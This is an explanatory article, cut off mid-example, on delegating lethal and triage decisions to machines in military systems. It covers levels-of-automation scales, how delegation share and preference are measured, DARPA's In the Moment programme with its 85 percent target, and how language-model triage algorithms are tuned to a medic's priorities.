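# Delegating lethal and medical decisions to machines in military systems, and how delegation is measured

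## What delegation means and how it can be counted

Delegation means giving another agent the authority to make a decision one would otherwise make oneself. Officers have always delegated to other people, and armed forces now also delegate to software, or are preparing to. Some of these decisions determine who lives. Medical programs can triage casualties, ranking them for treatment or evacuation when there are more than the medics can handle. Targeting programs can propose whom or what to attack. Either kind of program counts as a decision-support system as long as a person formally makes the decision. An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

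Ministries, manufacturers and campaigners usually describe how far delegation has gone with a phrase, such as "a human in the loop", or a percentage. These can refer to different things, and a system can score high on one and low on another.

A medic who reaches four wounded soldiers must choose whom to treat first. The first step is to find out who is breathing, how fast each pulse is, and where the blood is coming from. The next is to estimate who will die within minutes and who can wait an hour. The medic then chooses a soldier and applies a tourniquet. Sensors can collect the facts, and a program can make the estimates and rank the soldiers. The medic still has to apply the tourniquet, but a program could carry out some other decisions by itself, such as assigning seats on a helicopter.

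An air-defence crew with an unknown object on its radar goes through the same steps. The radar detects and tracks the object, an operator or a program classifies it as an airliner, a friendly aircraft or a missile, a person or a program decides to fire, and the interceptor steers itself to the target. People argue about whether a machine should classify the object or decide to fire, but few mind it doing the detecting or steering. The crew can also hold its fire, and often should, whereas a medic who treats nobody has probably made the worst choice available.

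### In, on and off the loop

The most common terms for describing delegation come from control engineering, where a loop is a cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can watch the system and stop it. A person off the loop (some writers prefer "out of") takes no part once the system is running. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a critique by a United States Army lawyer, reports that the phrase "in the loop" was already used in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided systems only into those with a human in the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch applied the three categories to weapons in 2012.

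Officers who want to move humans from "in the loop" to "on the loop" give speed as the reason. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then the commander of North American air defence, told a Senate committee in 2020 that machines should make the decisions they can, so that the system works fast enough to be useful, while people keep the decisions that are ethically theirs. This aim is reasonable if someone can specify in advance which decisions people should keep.

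The idea of a loop does not help much with that, because its meaning depends on which task the loop covers. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a chosen volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates the interception. The pilot is in the loop if it covers the decision to launch, but out of it if it covers guidance to the target. DiNapoli makes the same point with adaptive cruise control: a driver is in the loop of driving the car but only on the loop of keeping the distance to the car ahead. Likewise, the medic is in the loop of treatment because no casualty is treated without her, but if a program has ranked the casualties and she starts at the top of its list, nobody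 was in the loop of ranking them.

DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no threshold for how much the person has to do. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, gives two examples of how little might be enough: pressing a button to start an attack, or programming a weapon for its mission. Being on the loop can also be a poor job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the jobs that automation was creating as ones with very high responsibility and very little to do. People in such jobs must notice a rare failure after hours without one.

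### Three scales

Engineers had a finer instrument before the loop became a political phrase. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about remote-controlled underwater vehicles, with their manipulator arms and sensors, and the ten levels of automation in their report have since travelled a long way from the sea. In paraphrase:

1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of giving the computer a finished decision to carry out.
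2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person is free to ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not perform it.
5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports to the person afterwards.
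8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and itself determines whether to report.

Levels 2 to 5 put a person in the loop, level 6 puts one on the loop, and from level 7 upwards the person is off the loop and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns later. The most important step for weapons is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, so it will not fire if the air-defence crew has fallen asleep. At level 6 it acts unless a person objects, so it will fire at every target it selects while they sleep. In triage, waiting for approval can be the greater risk, because the helicopter stays on the ground if the medic is too busy to answer.

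A single scale of automation has a weakness, which is that it assigns one level to a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system is described by four values.

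Some invented numbers show what the profile adds. Score each function from 0 (manual) to 10 (automatic). One triage program reads the casualties' monitors and estimates the severity of every wound, then leaves the ranking and the treatment to the medic: 10, 10, 0, 0. Another has no sensors. The medic examines the casualties and types in her own assessment, and the program fixes the order of evacuation and dispatches the vehicles: 0, 0, 10, 10. Both average 5. With one of them the medic decides who waits, and with the other the program does. Replace the monitors with a radar and the vehicles with missiles, and the same average covers both a crew that fires on a machine's warning and a machine that fires on a crew's warning. (The average is dubious arithmetic in any case. The levels are ranks, and level 10 is not twice level 5.)

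Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes the work people still do as well as replacing part of it. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which twelve professional pilots carried out attacks in a flight simulator under three conditions. In the first, the pilots did all the targeting by hand. In the second, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. In the third, the computer also released the weapon. The pilots always did a separate tracking task manually, and their tracking error was significantly higher when they also did the targeting by hand. It also differed between the two automated conditions, even though only control of the weapon had changed. These results support a case for delegation, because a person relieved of one step may do another better. But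 a simulator experiment with twelve pilots cannot establish how large the gain would be in combat, or what happens when the computer identifies the wrong target.

Any such model may also predict behaviour poorly outside the laboratory. In an exchange with fellow researcher Kaber about the evidence for these models, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators of complex systems do. This is a good reason to treat a level as a description of what the machine is permitted to do, and to use other evidence for what the person does.

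Noel Sharkey's scale, made for weapons, puts the person's conduct back in. Sharkey, a computer scientist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, had discussed human supervision of weapons at length in a book chapter, Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*. A short paper for diplomats, Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, has five levels, which like the ten above run from most human control to least:

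| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has restricted time to veto | Unacceptable |
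| 5 | A program selects a target and starts the attack with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, in which a person approves the machine's choice of target, although this is what most people would picture on hearing that there is a human in the loop. His reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Because this argument is psychological, the verdict on level 3 should depend on the approver and the working conditions. An approver with an hour, a second source of information and a habit of saying no may well control an attack better than a tired officer who picks the target himself. Sharkey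 himself warns that at level 2, unless people have the time and attention to deliberate, they are tempted to take the top item on a ranked list, which is also the kind of list triage software produces.

At level 4, small changes in wording affect how long a person has to stop the machine. Sheridan and Verplank gave the person plenty of time, while Sharkey gives restricted time, which he thinks leaves no room for doubt. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who adapted the scale for proposed rules on weapons, don't specify a time. At their level 4, a human supervises the program and retains the power to override it, whether the human has two seconds to do so or twenty minutes. International proposals for grading human control over weapons have the same problem.

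### Four measures and one example

All three scales describe the authority written into a system's design, which anyone with access to the software and the standing orders could determine before the system made any decisions. People may use "the level of delegation" to mean this authority or one of three other quantities.

Delegation share is the fraction of decisions in a given class that the machine makes without a person deciding the case. Measuring it requires a log and agreement on what counts as one decision. For example, if a program ranks forty casualties and a medic moves two of them without looking at the rest, the share is zero if the whole ranking counts as one decision, because the medic made it, but 95 percent if each placement counts as a decision, because the program made thirty-eight of the forty.

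Delegation preference is how often people choose one decision-maker over another when asked which they would delegate to. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set a target of 85 percent delegation preference for its work on triage. The target concerns what people would choose, so we can't infer from it what fraction of decisions a machine makes.

The effective human contribution is whatever the person's presence changes. The time available for each review and the override rate are both indicators of it. The override rate is the fraction of machine recommendations or actions that a person rejects or stops, and it is most informative when calculated only for cases where the machine was wrong.

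In a hypothetical case, a program issues 1,000 recommendations, such as to strike a building or to send a casualty to the back of the queue, and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer must rule on each recommendation before it takes effect. She rejects 10 of the wrong ones and approves the other 990 recommendations.

The reviewer is in the loop by design, at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and level 3 on Sharkey's. Nothing happens without her, so the delegation share is zero and a spokesman can truthfully report 100 percent human approval. She overrides 10 of the 1,000 recommendations, or 1 percent, which could reflect either an excellent program or an inattentive reviewer. But 100 of the recommendations are errors, and she catches only 10 of them and lets 90 pass. Of the 990 recommendations that take effect, 900 are right, or 90.9 percent, compared with 90 percent without her.

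Review times can provide some warning of this before anyone has counted errors. At thirty seconds a case, 1,000 reviews take eight hours and twenty minutes, a full shift. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer would have needed more than eighty hours.

Her delegation preference is another separate measure. Suppose a researcher shows her twenty similar cases and asks each time whether she would rather leave the decision to the program or to a colleague. If she picks the program fourteen times, her preference is 70 percent. That number can't be calculated from the log, and she may have given those answers because nobody told her about the 90 errors.

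If one line of the design changes so that each recommendation takes effect unless she stops it within a minute, and she stops the same 10, the machine makes 990 of the 1,000 decisions without her. The delegation share rises from zero to 99 percent, even though the same buildings are destroyed and the same casualties wait.

Delegation may still have been the right choice. A medic or an intelligence officer working without the program might have made 200 errors in the same 1,000 cases, so the program may have halved the number of errors. Having a person approve every recommendation also leaves someone answerable for each decision, even if she corrects few of them. The override rate over errors is an imperfect measure. A reviewer who rejected every tenth recommendation without reading it would catch about 10 of the 100 errors but also reject about 90 good recommendations, so wrongful rejections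 need to be counted too. The measure also depends on knowing which recommendations were wrong. The organisers of a trial may know this, but after a real strike or mass-casualty event it may never be established, and competent medics can disagree about the right order in triage.

### Trust and the willingness to delegate

People's preferences about delegation reveal little about what machines do. Researchers measure them mostly because they want to measure trust, and a willingness to hand over a decision looks like a form of trust they can count.

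Much of this work relies on a definition of trust that was developed for people in firms, decades before the present software. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. The paper distinguishes trust from the risk-taking that may follow. A supervisor who lets an employee handle an important account has taken a risk by delegating, while her trust is the willingness to delegate that she had beforehand. In the model, she delegates if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation, so the same level of trust can lead her to delegate when the stakes are low but not when they are high.

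It is debatable whether Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust applies to software. They meant trust in another party that the truster perceives as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants in the hope of rain takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Automation researchers have mostly used the definition anyway.

*Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) uses delegation as a surrogate for trust, on the grounds that trust comes before delegation and that other measures, from questionnaires to skin response, agree poorly with one another. In its experiment, 192 people playing imagery analysts saw 21 pictures annotated by a simulated AI and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate the decision to AI in future. Those who first had to say whether they agreed with the AI gave higher ratings than those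 who only acknowledged its advice. Participants were not told that the simulated AI was right 48 percent of the time.

The order of the questions changed the measure even though the quality of the machine stayed the same. The measure also depends on the cut-off. The researchers counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate, partly because earlier studies had found that people trusted machines only when the machines performed correctly 70 to 80 percent of the time. But that range describes how reliably a machine performs, while a rating of 75 is a position on a slider, so the two figures are hardly comparable.

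The wording of survey questions can distort measurements in a similar way. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers that 30,994 people in 35 countries gave in the summer of 2023. It rightly distinguishes accepting AI, which means using it, from delegating to it, which means ceding authority. A person may think a system capable and still refuse to let it act as a doctor. Of the survey's four roles, people were most willing to give AI the role of companion, followed by mental-health adviser, children's teacher and doctor. But the statements about the companion and the mental-health adviser began "I would use", while those about the teacher and the doctor began "I would let", so some of the difference in willingness may come from the wording rather than the roles.

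Actual handovers are also imperfect evidence of trust. Mayer and colleagues observe that people cooperate without trust when they lack an alternative. A lone medic with thirty casualties may follow a program's ranking because she has no time to make her own. Her delegation share would be close to 100 percent, but it would reflect the shortage of medics rather than her trust in the program. Giving people a free choice between two decision-makers in a laboratory removes that pressure, but it also means that no real casualties are at stake. Under the 1995 definition, being willing to take a risk carries no risk in itself, so a laboratory can study willingness safely. Whether the same medic would hand over the decision in the field also depends on the danger she sees there.

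## DARPA's target of an 85 percent delegation preference

In March 2022 DARPA invited researchers to build software that medics would be willing to put in charge of triage, and it set a numerical target for that willingness. In its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA took the definition of trust from Mayer and colleagues and narrowed it to a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm.

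A decision counts as "difficult" here if trusted experts often disagree about it, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure, scarce supplies and conflicting values complicate the choice. Suppose two soldiers are bleeding equally badly and there is one unit of blood. One surgeon might give it to the younger soldier and another to the soldier who can return to the fight sooner, without either making a medical mistake.

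Software is usually approved by comparing its answers with the correct ones and counting the errors, but such cases have no correct answers to compare against. DARPA instead chose to measure how closely software resembles people the military already trusts. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024), by Matt Turek, the programme's manager at its launch, contrasts this approach with measuring error rates and names risk tolerance, rule following and human values among the traits that software might copy. The programme calls these traits decision-making attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how someone decides. An alignment score, usually from 0 to 1, expresses how closely an algorithm's choices match the attributes of a trusted person or group.

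The idea came from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers compare an algorithm's outline with the range of outlines that experts have drawn, and count it as comparable to human work if it falls within that range. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) proposes to treat triage the same way. The analogy is weaker than it looks because an organ usually has an edge, even if the scan is blurred, so agreement with the experts is some evidence that an outline is right. Triage may have no right answer about who should get blood, in which case agreement is evidence only that the algorithm decides as the experts do.

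### What DARPA asked for

DARPA wanted algorithms that could make these decisions with no person in or on the loop, and it ruled out any approach that needed one for the difficult decisions, either in the programme's tests or in later operational use. It also ruled out work on hardware and sensing, so the research did not cover tasks such as finding a pulse or tying a tourniquet. DARPA planned to give the algorithms a computer-readable description of each casualty. The programme therefore addressed only one of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish, selecting a decision, and automated it fully.

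DARPA said it went straight to the far end of the scale to learn the limits of the method. Despite this restriction, Turek expected the research to support both full automation and partly automated systems in which people could override the algorithm, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023).

The call gives two examples of the long-term need, although DARPA told contractors not to build either directly. In the first, soldiers with little medical training have wounded comrades and no expert within reach, so an algorithm modelled on a group of experienced triage decision-makers makes the choices for them. In the second, an algorithm tuned to the commander of a combat support hospital, who might be a colonel and a trauma surgeon, makes triage decisions throughout the hospital.

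DARPA divided the work among several contractors. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology were to measure human attributes, while Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research built the algorithms. CACI was to run the evaluation, and DARPA had barred the evaluator from also working on the technology under test. A fourth group, from the University of Maryland and the Institute for Defense Analyses, was to work on policy and ethics.

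The call sets three preliminary targets for each phase:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation preference: how often triage professionals choose an aligned algorithm over a baseline algorithm | 60 percent | 85 percent |
| Intraclass correlation between the alignment score and people's reported trust | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Tuning: where the algorithm's attributes must fall | Within the largest cluster in a trusted group | Within the range of one trusted person |

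The Phase 2 target is 85 percent in DARPA's table but 80 percent in the text on the next page. DARPA seems to have settled on the higher figure, since Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* also gives 85 percent for Phase 2.

Developers tune an aligned algorithm to the attributes of particular people. The baseline has no information about those attributes, and the simplest way to make a baseline is to turn the tuning off.

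The intraclass correlation is a check on the alignment score. It measures how closely the score agrees with volunteers' trust in an algorithm, which they rate on a questionnaire after dealing with it. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and one near 0 would mean that the score does not indicate trust. For measures of trust, DARPA called values between 0.25 and 0.4 medium and values above 0.4 strong. Even at 0.5, many algorithms could score high on alignment but low on trust, or the reverse.

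For the third target, researchers place each decision-maker in a space where each axis is an attribute, such as risk tolerance. One person occupies a smaller region of this space than a group of trusted people, whose region is fairly wide, so Phase 2 requires finer tuning. DARPA expected the trusted group to have perhaps three to five people.

### The blinded comparison

The delegation preference comes from an experiment that DARPA sketched in the call and left open to revision:

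1. Researchers write triage scenarios with questions, mostly a choice from a few options, such as which of two casualties to treat first.
2. An aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and an experienced human triage professional each answer the questions.
3. The evaluators remove the labels and show the three sets of answers to other triage professionals.
4. Those professionals choose a decision-maker. The question, as Turek put it, might be "which decision-maker would they delegate to".
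5. The evaluators count how often the professionals prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline.

Removing the labels stops a medic from accepting or rejecting an answer because a machine gave it. The human participant serves as a control, so that the evaluators can also see whether medics prefer human decisions to algorithmic ones. That comparison has no target, so an aligned algorithm could reach 85 percent against the baseline even if medics always preferred the human's decisions.

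The design is a good test of whether alignment makes a difference. If the two algorithms differ only in the tuning, and medics keep choosing the tuned one, the tuning is the likely reason. But the contractors who build the aligned algorithms also supply the baselines, and a baseline that is poor for other reasons would make the 85 percent target easy to reach. The evaluators would have to confirm that the baseline is a competent program that lacks only the tuning.

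A medic choosing at random between two options would score 50 percent on average. The odds of reaching the Phase 1 target of 60 percent by luck depend on the number of choices, which DARPA left to the evaluator. With 20 choices, the medic would score 60 percent or higher about one time in four. With 100 choices, that would happen about three times in a hundred. The medic would reach the Phase 2 target of 85 percent only about once in 800 attempts, even with just 20 choices.

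DARPA's reasons for setting the targets at 60 and 85 are less clear. A footnote attributes them to research on the performance of triage nurses and lists three papers, all on the accuracy of nurses' triage. Accuracy requires a correct answer, which the programme's difficult decisions lack by definition. DARPA may have reasoned that medics' preferences are unlikely to be more consistent than nurses' triage, but it published no calculation linking the two. The cut-off of 75 on the imagery analysts' slider had a similar problem.

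### What 85 percent means for who decides

The 85 percent target describes a choice between two machines, so it is compatible with almost any delegation share.

Imagine a medic who considers 100 triage decisions. For each one, a researcher asks whether she would keep the decision or delegate it to software, and she delegates 30. The researcher then asks, for all 100, which of two algorithms she would choose if she had to delegate, and she chooses the aligned one 85 times. Her delegation preference is 85 percent, which meets the Phase 2 target, and her delegation share is 30 percent. If she trusted no software and kept all 100 decisions, her delegation share would be zero, but her delegation preference could still be 85 percent.

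Now suppose her commander orders the unit to run the aligned algorithm off the loop for this class of decision. The machine decides all 100 cases, including the 70 she would have kept and the 15 where she would have preferred the baseline. Her preference is still 85 percent, but it no longer has any effect. She cannot override the machine, so there is no override rate that could reveal its mistakes.

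The same average can also result from different patterns of disagreement. Suppose 20 medics each make 20 choices, and 340 of the 400 choices, or 85 percent, favour the aligned algorithm. Every medic might have chosen it 17 times out of 20, or 17 medics might have chosen it every time and three never. In the second case, an order to use the algorithm everywhere would put three medics under a decision-maker they had always rejected, probably because their priorities differ from those it copies.

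### Who holds the decision when nobody is on the loop

When a system takes people off the loop, humans still make some of the decisions, but earlier and in a different office. Somebody chooses the trusted people whom the algorithm will imitate. Researchers choose which attributes count and write the questions that measure them. Somebody else decides which casualties, places and kinds of decision the algorithm may handle.

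The choice of reference group has the widest effect. DARPA envisioned a carefully chosen group of experts whose way of deciding would become the standard for triage algorithms across the entire force. It did not require the experts to agree, and it wanted the method to record their differences. But an algorithm can meet the Phase 1 target by matching the largest cluster of experts. If three of five experts favour treating the worst wounded first and two favour those most likely to survive, an algorithm that copies the three meets the target. The preference of three experts could therefore determine the order of treatment for thousands of people.

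The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off. In off-the-loop triage, no one signs off. The medic at the scene has neither kind of authority over the ranking, while the people who chose the experts and attributes have a great deal of real authority, though they may never hear of a particular casualty.

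The hospital commander is in the most awkward position, because DARPA expected this leader to bear responsibility for every decision in the hospital, including those of an autonomous system. DARPA concluded that the algorithm would have to be closely aligned with the commander before he or she would trust it off the loop. The commander would take part in a question-and-answer session with the algorithm before deployment. DARPA wanted the method to need no more than hundreds of questions for a whole domain, so a commander might answer 200 questions and, months later, be responsible for 2,000 of the algorithm's decisions.

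That arrangement is not obviously worse than the present one. A commander cannot be present for every casualty and already answers for the decisions of subordinates, some of them new. The algorithm would at least have a record of what the commander wanted. But a subordinate can recognize a case unlike anything discussed beforehand and go and ask. An algorithm that must work without a human on the loop can't do this, so the commander's protection lies mainly in the limits on its use. DARPA assigned the policy team to draft a certification model to determine who would benefit from such algorithms and when adopting them would be appropriate. Those rules would have more influence than the 85 percent target on how much the machine decides.

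### When delegation is justified

Whether a medic would be right to delegate is a separate question from whether she would choose to, and decision theory can treat the first question exactly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) considers a principal, who could decide for herself, and an agent, which could decide for her. The principal is uncertain about three things that matter: how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and its reach, meaning the kinds of problem and action open to it.

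Universal delegation means being willing to hand over any decision problem whatever. For this, the principal must expect the agent's choice to be at least as good, by her own values, as any option she could pick herself, and this must hold for every set of options. When the two share the same values, an earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues shows that the condition amounts to total trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t, if she learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must expect the same:

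E(X | the agent's expectation of X ≥ t) ≥ t

E is the principal's own expectation, and X could be the number of casualties who survive under some plan. If she learned that the algorithm's expected number of survivors was at least eight but her own was still six, she would not totally trust it.

The requirement is stricter when the agent's values may differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that the principal can rationally delegate every decision only if learning exactly what the agent believes and wants would lead her to share its preferences between actions. If they would still rank even one pair of actions differently, some possible decision problem comes down to choosing between those two, and the agent will choose the one she thinks worse. Universal delegation therefore requires near-perfect alignment.

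Restricting the problems changes the result. In an example from the paper, a principal has no idea whether it will rain and must decide whether to buy a bet that pays a dollar if it does. Her forecaster always leans the right way but is underconfident. He puts the chance of rain at 60 percent when rain is coming and at 40 percent when it isn't. Whatever the bet costs, she should let him decide, because between 40 and 60 cents he buys only winning bets, and at other prices he does what she would have done without him. But they would disagree if the bet cost 90 cents and she heard him say 60 percent. She would know that it will rain and want to buy, while he would refuse.

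For a limited class of problems, Herrmann and colleagues propose adding up what each decision-maker's errors would cost the principal, weighted by how likely each problem is. If L stands for this expected loss, she should delegate when

L(agent) ≤ L(principal)

The agent may be misaligned and still pass, as long as its better information saves more than its different values cost.

In another of their examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she always opens it, she averages 2. Bob learns one value that is not in the box. If he shared Alice's values and chose for her, she would average 2.33, so she should delegate. But Bob's own payoff is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, with equal chance, so he is sometimes too keen to open the box and sometimes too cautious. Across the twelve possible cases, Alice now averages 1.92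 if she delegates. She loses slightly more from Bob's misalignment than she gains from his extra knowledge, so she should open the box herself.

The example also shows that an agent can meet the 85 percent target even when Alice would do better not to delegate to it. If a third character opened the box on the toss of a coin, Alice would get 1 on average. Asked to choose between Bob and the coin-tosser, she should choose Bob every time, a delegation preference of 100 percent, although she would do better by delegating to neither. DARPA's target compares two agents, but the case for delegating depends on comparing an agent with the person who would otherwise decide. The human control in the blinded experiment could supply that comparison, at least roughly, so it deserves more attention than a control usually gets.

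Where no answer key exists, a high delegation preference among experienced medics may be the best available evidence that an algorithm's values are tolerable, and a blinded choice is better evidence than a questionnaire about AI in general. The preference is weaker evidence of accuracy. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for a related project, describes the key attributes as shaping an expert's decisions "outside of their competence and expertise". Evaluators must therefore test separately whether the algorithm can distinguish a blocked airway from a broken arm.

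Medics may also misjudge how closely an algorithm matches them. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) uses a general model, in which a user can delegate a choice to AI to save the effort of studying it, to show how such misperceptions distort the decision to delegate. A medic who overestimates the match will hand over cases she should keep. The evaluators can look for this error by comparing delegation preferences with alignment scores, but a score based on the wrong attributes would miss it too.

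The last of the three factors, reach, limits how far any result generalizes. In DARPA's tests, the algorithms mostly choose among a few fixed options, though the agency wanted the builders to explain how their systems could handle open-ended questions by the end of Phase 2. An algorithm that composes its own plan can choose something better or worse than any option it would have been given, so a preference measured on fixed options would not show that medics should accept its plans. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn from repeated trials when to delegate, but they add that this works less well as the stakes rise. In triage, the trials would have to be simulations.

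### How the programme has changed

The original plan was to move from small-unit triage in Phase 1 to mass-casualty triage in Phase 2. According to Kitware, Phase 2 began in April 2025 with a focus on "human-off-the-loop delegation" and extended the work beyond medicine into cybersecurity. If the phase keeps to its planned 18 months, it will end in October 2026. By 2024 the programme had a new manager, Patrick Shafto of the agency's Information Innovation Office, according to DARPA's podcast *When should machines decide?* (2024).

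Cyber defence fits the definition of a difficult domain quite well. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes how defenders must weigh the confidentiality of data against its integrity and availability. Taking a hospital's server offline may keep an intruder away from patients' records, but it also keeps doctors away from them. In a CSIS interview, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Turek discussed what a defensive agent in a separate programme might be allowed to do, such as shutting down parts of a network or changing firewall rules. Here too, people who will not be present during the attack would have to rank the network's functions in advance and decide which ones the agent could sacrifice.

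The extension makes the 85 percent figure harder to justify, because Kitware gives it as the goal for all of Phase 2. The accuracy of triage nurses implies very little about network defenders, even if it implies something about medics.

The underlying idea is also still a hypothesis. In answers to small firms' questions in August 2025, DARPA wrote that alignable algorithms should make a particular person more willing to delegate, and that "we need to understand what to align to". It had no standard set of attributes and was paying for a research project to find attributes that predict trust. CoVar (2026), an AI company, announced in April 2026 that it had won a contract under that project.

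On its current page for the programme, DARPA asks whether aligning "super intelligence" with individual humans affects their willingness to delegate. It no longer refers to algorithmic decision-makers, and the page gives no percentage target. DARPA plans to run the tests in virtual reality, where the pressure on a medic is closer to that of a real emergency. It also aims to develop a theory that predicts which decisions people will delegate across different domains.

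## How a triage algorithm is matched to one person's priorities

To copy a medic's priorities, researchers give her a questionnaire of hard triage cases and convert her answers into a score for each decision-making attribute. In a new case, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute. A short formula then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's scores. Kitware built its algorithm for DARPA's programme this way. An earlier version instead told the language model what sort of person to imitate.

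### What the questionnaire measures

Moral psychologists have long studied people's values by making them choose between two defensible actions, and the triage questions borrow this method. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published 62 such scenarios as the Medical Triage Alignment dataset. Cognitive scientists wrote each scenario so that one answer would show a high value of some attribute and another a low value. The writer labelled the answers, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The dataset covers six attributes, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with triage experts:

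| Attribute | What a person with a high value tends to do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rule, even where an exception might save time or effort | 3 |
| Fairness | Treat everyone the same way, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Avoid uncertainty, accepting a somewhat lower expected benefit for a narrower range of outcomes | 8 |
| Continuing care | Keep treating current patients rather than switch to new ones | 12 |
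| Moral desert | Favour patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Seek the best outcome for the whole group, which may mean withholding care that is unlikely to help | 21 |

Some of these attributes conflict by definition. For example, nobody can act on both fairness and moral desert in a case about a criminal and his victim, because fairness means ignoring what a patient has done and moral desert means considering it.

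The programme's evaluators later worked with four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define as follows:

- Merit focus is how far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone prioritises patients by their degree of association with the decision-maker's own military unit.
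- Personal safety is how far someone puts their own safety first when facing potential danger during triage.
- Search or stay is how far someone prioritises searching for more casualties over treating the current ones.

Merit focus is close to moral desert, and search or stay is roughly the reverse of continuing care. A Kitware poster on the same programme calls merit focus "moral judgment" and affiliation focus "ingroup bias", with nearly the same definitions. A medic might accept a high score for affiliation focus more readily than for ingroup bias.

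### From answers to a decision

The 2024 labels were only high or low. *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, a Kitware poster by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, uses scenarios in which each answer has a score from 0 to 100. In one scenario, a medic at a remote base is under orders to treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally. Her two patients are a soldier from her unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe puncture wound in the thigh. Treating the soldier first scores 100 for ingroup bias, and treating the enemy first scores 10.

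The simplest way to get a value from a person's answers is to average these labels. If a medic answers five questions about merit and picks options labeled 100, 90, 100, 70 and 90, her average is 90, or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which becomes the algorithm's target.

For each new case, the language model receives a definition of the attribute, an explanation of the scale, a description of the casualties, the list of options, and a few similar cases with their correct scores. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the five most similar cases and has the model write out its reasoning before it scores the options side by side. The system then uses ordinary arithmetic to pick an option from the scores, so anyone can inspect the scores behind the choice.

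In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model, Mistral 7B, a case in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. The baseline model chose to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries were more severe. When instructed to value moral desert highly, the model instead chose the person who had tried to stop the thief, on the grounds that this person had more "moral merit".

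That experiment used an instruction rather than ratings, but some invented ratings show how the distance formula would handle the same case. Suppose the model gives a merit rating of 0.2 to treating the thief first and 0.8 to treating the other person first. With the medic's target of 0.9, the distances are:

- Thief first: |0.2 − 0.9| = 0.7
- Other person first: |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1

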